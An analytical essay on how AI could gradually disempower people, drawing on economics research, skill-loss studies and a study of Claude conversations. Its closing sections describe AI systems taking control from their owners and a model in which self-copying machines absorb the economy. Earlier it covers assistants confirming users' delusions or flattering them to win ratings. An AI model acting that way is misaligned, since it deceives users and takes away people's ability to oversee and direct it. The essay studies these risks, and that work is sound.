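*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes such a cause. People influence the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But firms and governments also serve people because they depend on them. In the US, payments for labor equal about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending equals about 70%. A café caters to its customers because they have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

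If AI does the same work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to rivals that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. Firms that profit from the change can then spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

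Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay prosperous but lose influence over what the economy does. They call it absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Labor's share of GDP can shrink without wages falling. In Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work, labor's share approaches zero while wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If total wages stayed the same while GDP grew a hundredfold, labor's share would fall from 60% to 0.6%, but workers could buy as much as before.

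*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI with one funded by oil, which therefore needs its citizens less. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share much of the oil income through public jobs and subsidies but give citizens little political say. The two countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country starts with also matter.

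### Losing power while still being needed

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people. An informational disadvantage could reduce people's economic power earlier, while they still own homes and have jobs.

Workers can be needed and still keep little of the surplus they produce. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how feudal landlords depended on their tenants' labor but took nearly all the surplus as rent. Landlords could do this because harvests varied little from one tenant to another, so they knew how much each could pay, and because tenants had no other land to farm.

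Suppose a hospital would pay a nurse up to $90,000 a year and she would stay for as little as $60,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $75,000. If the hospital's software correctly predicts that she would accept $61,000, she could lose $14,000 a year, even though the hospital needs her as much as ever and output and employment would not change.

The two problems need different remedies. A second hospital that needs nurses would push her pay back up, however good the software is. If AI could do her job for $20,000, a second hospital would not help, because it would not need her either. Prediction alone cannot push her pay below $60,000, the least she will accept. But that minimum could fall if years of low pay use up her savings, or if other hospitals stop hiring.

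### A smaller share of a larger gain

Dealing with a more capable party can still make someone better off. Suppose the woodworker and her local shop create a surplus of $1,000 a month and split it evenly. A large retailer's AI agent then finds buyers abroad, which raises the surplus to $5,000, and offers her 15% of it. Her share falls from 50% to 15%, but her gain rises from $500 to $750, so she should take the offer.

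Her improved position depends partly on the shop she left. While that shop stays open, the retailer has to offer her more than $500. If it closes for lack of tables and she has no other buyer, the retailer could cut her gain to $100 and she would still be better off accepting. A deal that raises her income this year can therefore leave her with fewer alternatives next year.

Shares also matter when people compete for something in fixed supply. Suppose two groups each have an income of $100 and spend 30% of it on land, so each gets half the land. AI then raises one group's income to $140 and the other's to $560. The poorer group can buy 40% more of everything else but gets only a fifth of the land, 60% less than before. If people value land and other goods in proportion to what they spend on them, that group ends up about 4% worse off. It would be better off than before if AI also made other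 goods much cheaper.

Economists often answer worries about automation by citing comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring him, because each hour she spends typing takes an hour away from her legal work. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that this tradeoff doesn't apply to an AI system, because its owner can run a second copy to do the typing. The assistant's wage then cannot exceed the cost of running the copy. According to the essay, the theory would still hold if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At the US federal minimum of $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

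### Whether ownership and law would hold

People also receive income from what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Capable AI could invest for them, and if AI systems earned significant incomes, governments could tax those incomes at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers a corporate form for AI agents, adds that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI.

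*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* cites the landed aristocracy as a counterexample. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. If newcomers acquire 1% of all capital in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves in about 69 rounds, and if they acquire half each round, it falls below 1% in seven rounds.

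But the industrialists who replaced the aristocrats were people. To replace human owners in the same way, AI systems would have to be able to keep property, either because the law allowed it or because nobody could take it from them.

Owners can also lose control without losing their shares, because managers know far more about a company than its investors do. This gap in knowledge could widen if AI systems ran the company faster than anyone could follow. The owners would still receive dividends but would have trouble telling whether the payments should be larger.

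Ownership also depends on the state. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that most property is a row in a database, which counts only as long as a government enforces it. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to protect what they own. However, retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence in many democracies, so voting rights can matter even when voters aren't economically useful.

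### What a personal AI representative cannot settle

An AI representative that served only its user could restore much of what people lose in bargaining, but giving everyone an equally good one would not make them equally powerful. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that if everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same rate of return. Existing differences in wealth would then persist, and without wages, poorer people would have no way to catch up.

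Firms and governments would have representatives too, probably more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and the company can't hire one who thinks a thousand times faster. With AI, the side that pays for more computing power may get a much more capable advocate. In the Project Deal experiment, even the difference between two of Anthropic's models affected prices.

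Suppose a phone company spends $100,000 on computing power to negotiate an extra $50 from each of its 10,000 customers, gaining $500,000 in total. A customer with only $50 at stake would not spend $100,000 to resist, but all 10,000 together could match the company's spending by paying $10 each. Their AI representatives could make that easier to organize, although some customers would still be tempted to let the others pay.

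Better advice also doesn't give people any authority over a government. A citizen's AI representative might write a flawless appeal against a tax decision, but an official or a court would still decide the outcome. AI representatives would therefore help individuals most where laws already limit what firms and governments can do to them.

### How dependence on AI could grow

The longer people rely on AI agents, the harder it may be to stop. Brunnermeier describes two feedback loops that lead people to delegate more, and a gradual loss of the skills they would need to manage without the agents.

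In the learning loop, people delegate tasks to AI systems, the companies behind those systems learn from the requests, and the improved systems attract more requests. Users can give away valuable knowledge because they have to describe a problem before they get an answer. If an AI company learns enough from its customers, it could predict them better than they can predict themselves.

Companies can learn from their dealings with customers, as ZipRecruiter did when it tested prices, but there is little evidence that this gives them a lasting lead. Brunnermeier notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came close to the best Western models at a fraction of the cost in early 2025 and again in mid-2026. A user who can switch to a rival depends less on any one company, though no less on AI itself.

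The complexity loop starts when many AI agents interact in ways nobody can explain. The market becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they hand more decisions to AI, which complicates the market further. The stock market is partial evidence for this loop, since institutions use software to hide their large orders from faster traders' software. But small investors can still buy shares without understanding any of this.

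People can also learn from AI systems they do not understand at first. Brunnermeier cites research showing that Go players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo's victory.

His examples of lost fallbacks are maps and cash. People who use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way without it, and paper maps become harder to buy. As digital payments replace cash, the machines and depots that supply it disappear. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, card payments failed and only cash worked.

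Experiments suggest that some abilities weaken quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This drop came right after they lost the tool and may not last.

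*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once they no longer had it. Some of them may already have been weaker at puzzles.

The most discussed evidence from working life comes from colonoscopies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI that spots growths called adenomas. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterward. But the patients differed between the two periods, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall.

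None of these studies tested bargaining. A woodworker whose agent handles every sale would probably stop keeping track of prices, but she could relearn them by asking a few shops. If all the shops also left their pricing to AI agents, she might not find anyone who knew the prices.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They counted people as disempowered if they came to believe false things, made value judgments that were not their own or acted against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when an assistant confirmed a user's delusions or a user handed over a series of personal decisions.

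Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. This may be an undercount, because few people return to report a regret.

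Another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

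Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than average. Developers still train models partly on human feedback, so this training could make assistants better at pleasing people without improving how well they serve people's interests.

The study has little bearing on economic power, because someone can hold accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still have only one employer to choose from. It does cover the ability to judge, and some users deferred to Claude on financial decisions. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill is not always disempowering. Few people can navigate by the stars, but those with satellite navigation don't need to. By the same reasoning, forgetting how to haggle would disempower people only if it left them unable to tell whether their agent was serving them well.

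### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that worsens the loss of power, and omit that people also interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before AI is powerful enough to cause the changes people fear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

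The recent US bans on surveillance pricing support this objection. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to win political fights, but retailers have lost several of them.

However, people have to notice a problem before they can resist it. Instacart's shoppers and London's Uber drivers could notice theirs only by pooling their information, so losses of this kind may provoke less resistance than lost jobs.

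### AI systems or their owners

When a household loses money to an AI agent, its lost economic power could go to the agent's owner or to the AI system. One test is how much control the owner has. The owner of a trading firm has the power if they can shut down its software, change its strategy or give the profits to charity. But if they can't understand what the software does, or would lose the business by interfering with it, much of that power has passed to the AI system, even though the account is in the owner's name.

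*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it much more likely that a few people will end up with most of the power than that all humans will lose it. It doubts that the leaders of major governments and AI companies would let competition disempower them if their AI systems told them honestly where it was heading. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power, even if AI does what its developers intend, is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise expects AI that replaces labor to entrench those who already have power.

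*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that even if AI systems do what their users want, people will voluntarily give them more and more control, until AI systems decide the future. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model of how AI systems could absorb the whole economy. Machines in the model can produce goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves too readily. Buyers cannot reliably tell mutants from sound machines, much as buyers in Akerlof's model cannot tell bad cars from good ones. The mutants spread until machines produce only more machines and human consumption falls to zero.

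The evidence on trading and pricing fits a transfer of power to owners much better. High-frequency trading firms, stock wholesalers, ZipRecruiter and Uber all belong to people, who decide what to do with the profits. Taxes, competition and collective bargaining could return some of that money to the people who lost it. These remedies would not be enough if the owners could no longer direct their AI systems, because somebody would first have to regain control of the systems.
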